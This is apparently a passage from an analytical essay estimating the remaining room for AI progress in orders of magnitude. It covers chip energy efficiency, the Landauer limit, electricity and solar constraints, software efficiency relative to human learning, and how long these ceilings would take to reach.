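### Memory, heat and cost

An AI chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. Ho and colleagues list approximate energies of 150 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit operation and 5,000 for reading a single bit from a separate memory chip. Reading one 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations. Chips save much of this energy by using each number many times before fetching the next.

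Rubin can read 19.2 trillion bytes a second from memory. At 5,000 femtojoules per bit, that would take about 770 watts, or 43 percent of the chip's power. Newer memory probably uses less. But if a chip did spend 43 percent of its energy on memory, making its arithmetic 200 times as efficient without improving memory would make the chip only 2.3 times as efficient overall.

The 2-OOM estimate is optimistic in this respect, because Ho et al. base their wire lengths on the arithmetic units alone. But engineers can also improve memory and connections. Nvidia projects that Rubin systems will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its GB200 systems on one demanding task. Compared with Blackwell Ultra, which is slightly newer than GB200, Rubin performs only about 1.2 times as many operations per joule at 8 bits and 2.6 times as many at 4 bits, according to figures in Tom's Hardware.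 Nvidia chose the task, but the comparison still shows that useful work per joule can grow faster than operations per joule.

Chips turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, so cooling limits how closely engineers can pack them. By 2027, a single advanced server rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Spreading chips out makes cooling easier but slows communication, since light travels only 16 centimeters during one clock cycle of an H100. More efficient chips ease this problem, but adding more chips of the same design makes it worse.

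When chips are expensive, energy efficiency is also a poor measure of what limits AI companies. In 2023, an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculate that it would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. A chip that cost the same and used no electricity would make computation only 9 percent cheaper.

Cheaper manufacturing could do much more. If the H100 were free, computation would be 11 times as cheap, because electricity would be the only remaining cost. A 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would then reduce that cost, for a total gain of about 3.4 OOMs. So even conventional chips have at least 1 OOM more room to improve in cost than in energy efficiency. This matters for the returns to chip research because the estimates of r measure computation per dollar.

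### More chips

The 5 OOMs for chip production come from multiplying growth in AI's share of electricity by growth in the total energy supply. Forethought estimated in 2025 that data centers used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10 to 20 percent of that, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent of all electricity. It supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent. Solar power on Earth could then increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. The combined increase is 300,000-fold, or 5.5 OOMs, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

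AI has already used up some of that room. The IEA reports that data centers consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, while consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent. *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, cites another estimate of 447 terawatt-hours in 2025 and 565 in 2026. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so data centers' share is now between 1.5 and 2 percent.

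The growth rates also imply how much of this electricity went to AI. If other data centers grew by 10 percent in 2025, AI-focused ones made up about 22 percent of the total by the end of the year. If the others didn't grow at all, the share would be 44 percent. If the share was 22 percent and AI's use rose another 50 percent in 2026, AI would now use about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity.

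Growing from 0.5 percent of electricity to between 10 and 30 percent is a 20- to 60-fold increase, rather than 100-fold. With 35-fold as a middle value, the room to expand chip production on Earth falls from 5.5 to 5 OOMs. It would be about 4.7 OOMs if AI data centers already use 1 percent of electricity, the figure 80,000 Hours gives.

The 3,000-fold increase in energy is a far more extreme assumption. It would raise electricity generation to about 10,000 terawatts, a ninth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the light they receive would have to cover more than two-fifths of the planet, oceans included. If they covered only an area the size of Australia, electricity generation would increase about a hundredfold, and chip production could grow by 3.5 OOMs.

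Fusion power would need less land than solar power, but its waste heat would limit how much could be used. Releasing an extra 10,000 terawatts on Earth would add about 20 watts per square meter of its surface, several times the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases that people have added. Solar panels add less heat because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

The other 9 OOMs come from moving to space, which removes both limits. The sun emits about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Computers far from the sun could also run colder, and the Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature. At a tenth of room temperature, erasing a bit could take a tenth of the energy, but a cold object gives off heat so slowly that each watt would need 10,000 times as much radiator area.

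After that, growth would slow for a long time. Ord points out that the solar system has only one star and that expansion to others would be slow, with resources growing at most with the cube of time. Even a slow exponential eventually outpaces cubic growth.

### The totals, and software for comparison

The table compares Forethought's ceilings with the newer figures. The cautious version assumes conventional chips, the updated electricity share and solar panels covering an area the size of Australia.

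| Room for improvement in OOMs | Forethought, rounded | Forethought, before rounding | With newer figures | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 6 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| More chips on Earth | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Hardware on Earth | 11 | 12 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| With 12 OOMs of software | 23 | 24 | 23.5 | 17.7 |
| With all the sun's energy | 32 | 33 | 32.5 | not included |

Forethought's totals are 1 OOM lower than its inputs imply because it rounds down both hardware estimates before adding them. This discrepancy is small for numbers this uncertain. Assuming hardware near the Landauer limit instead of conventional chips changes the total by more than 4 OOMs.

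The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. A human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 30 years of learning take about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought projected that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, assuming training compute grows as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were as useful in the model as in the brain, the model's training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

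Human learning is not the limit either. In its simulation of a software explosion, Forethought lists ways to improve on it.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
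| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these gains gives 4 to 14 OOMs. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 5 OOMs needed to match human learning gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The simulation uses a middle value of 11, mainly because it assumes a training run of 10²⁸ operations instead of 10²⁹.

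The largest item in the list relies on a rule for language models, which calls for training a network on about 20 pieces of data for each adjustable connection. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but, by Forethought's count, receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, or one per second. No one knows whether the rule applies to brains.

Tom Davidson of Forethought says he interviewed various people and asked them to guess the sizes of possible gains. He agrees that the uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range. The total would also far exceed any past gain in training efficiency, such as the 2 orders of magnitude over three years that Epoch AI found for GPT-2-level models.

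Both estimates come to about 12 orders of magnitude, but that doesn't show that hardware and software have about the same room left. The hardware ceilings at least come from known physics, and their main uncertainty is how close engineers can get to them.

The software estimate also counts only improvements that make AI more capable with a given amount of training computation. Forethought thinks there may be much less room to train equally capable AI with less computation. Additional chips can also run more copies of an existing model, so they don't have this limitation.

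### How long the room would last

At past rates of progress, most of these ceilings are decades away.

| Ceiling | Recent growth per year | Time per OOM | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips, 2.2 OOMs | 40% | 7 years | 15 years |
| Near the Landauer limit, 6.5 OOMs | 40% | 7 years | 44 years |
| AI electricity on Earth, 5 OOMs | 50% | 6 years | 28 years |
| The same, with slower growth | 30% | 9 years | 44 years |

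The 30 percent comes from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, which projects that rate for the electricity use of the specialized servers that mainly run AI. Chips could also take longer to improve than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of computers since 2000, or about 9 years per OOM. From 1946 to 2000, efficiency doubled every 1.5 years.

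Without a large acceleration, then, the Landauer limit matters little for the next few decades. If AI makes chip progress ten times as fast, conventional chips reach their limit in a year and a half. To keep up the pace, manufacturers would have to switch almost at once to a new kind of chip, which might need new factories.

Progress would probably stop accelerating before it reached a ceiling. If r for chips falls steadily to zero at the limit, as r for software does in Forethought's simulation, then

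OOMs before r falls below 1 = room × (1 − 1/r)

where r on the right is its starting value. With a starting r of 3 and 6.5 OOMs of room, chip research could sustain acceleration by itself for 4.3 OOMs. With conventional chips, it could do so for only 1.5 OOMs, a factor of about 30, and with a starting r of 2 for only 1.1, a factor of about 13. Returns may not fall this smoothly, and cheaper manufacturing would add some room. But for chips of today's kind, the ceiling seems likely to cut the acceleration short even if current returns to research are high.

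Producing more chips would extend the intelligence explosion, since even the cautious estimate leaves 3.5 orders of magnitude of room for chip production. The two hardware feedback loops complement each other because chip research has high returns but may soon reach its limits, while chip production has lower returns but more room to grow.

### What an order of magnitude buys

Forethought treats about 3 OOMs of effective compute as one jump in ability the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This fits the recent pace of about 1 OOM a year, since those two models came out almost three years apart. By this measure, hardware on Earth could provide nearly four more jumps with the newer figures, or about two in the cautious version. Software could provide four, and the sun's remaining energy another three.

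Ho and colleagues offer an independent check on the cautious version. They calculate that a year-long training run could use about 10³⁵ operations, 10 billion times as many as GPT-4's, if it ran on conventional chips at their limit and consumed as much energy as the world did in 2021. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI company could train a model with about 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade. That would leave room for 6 more OOMs, or two jumps, without any increase in the world's energy supply, although no society would spend all its energy on one model.

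The conversion treats hardware and software as interchangeable. GPT-4 took roughly 30 to 70 times as much computation to train as GPT-3, or 1.5 to 1.8 OOMs, and better software accounts for the rest of the 3 OOMs between them. If software stopped improving, a jump of the same size would need all 3 OOMs from hardware. Hardware could still provide them, but the increase in computation from better or more chips would have to be about 20 times as large as it was between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

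More hardware could increase the size of the AI workforce as well as its ability. By a common rule of thumb, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training computation. A thousand times as much hardware (3 OOMs) could then train a model about 30 times as large and run about 30 times as many copies of it.

All of this assumes that ability keeps growing with effective compute as it has in the past. Forethought says this is arguably too generous, since companies may have to spend much of the extra compute producing good training data. But new designs could make better use of scale than past ones did.

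More fundamentally, Ord questions whether even unlimited effective compute would make an AI system good at everything, because much recent progress has come from tasks where a computer can check the answer. Where a computer can't, or where the training data lacks important information, ability could level off while the number of operations keeps rising. This applies to some of chipmaking, where only a production run can show whether a change to the process works.
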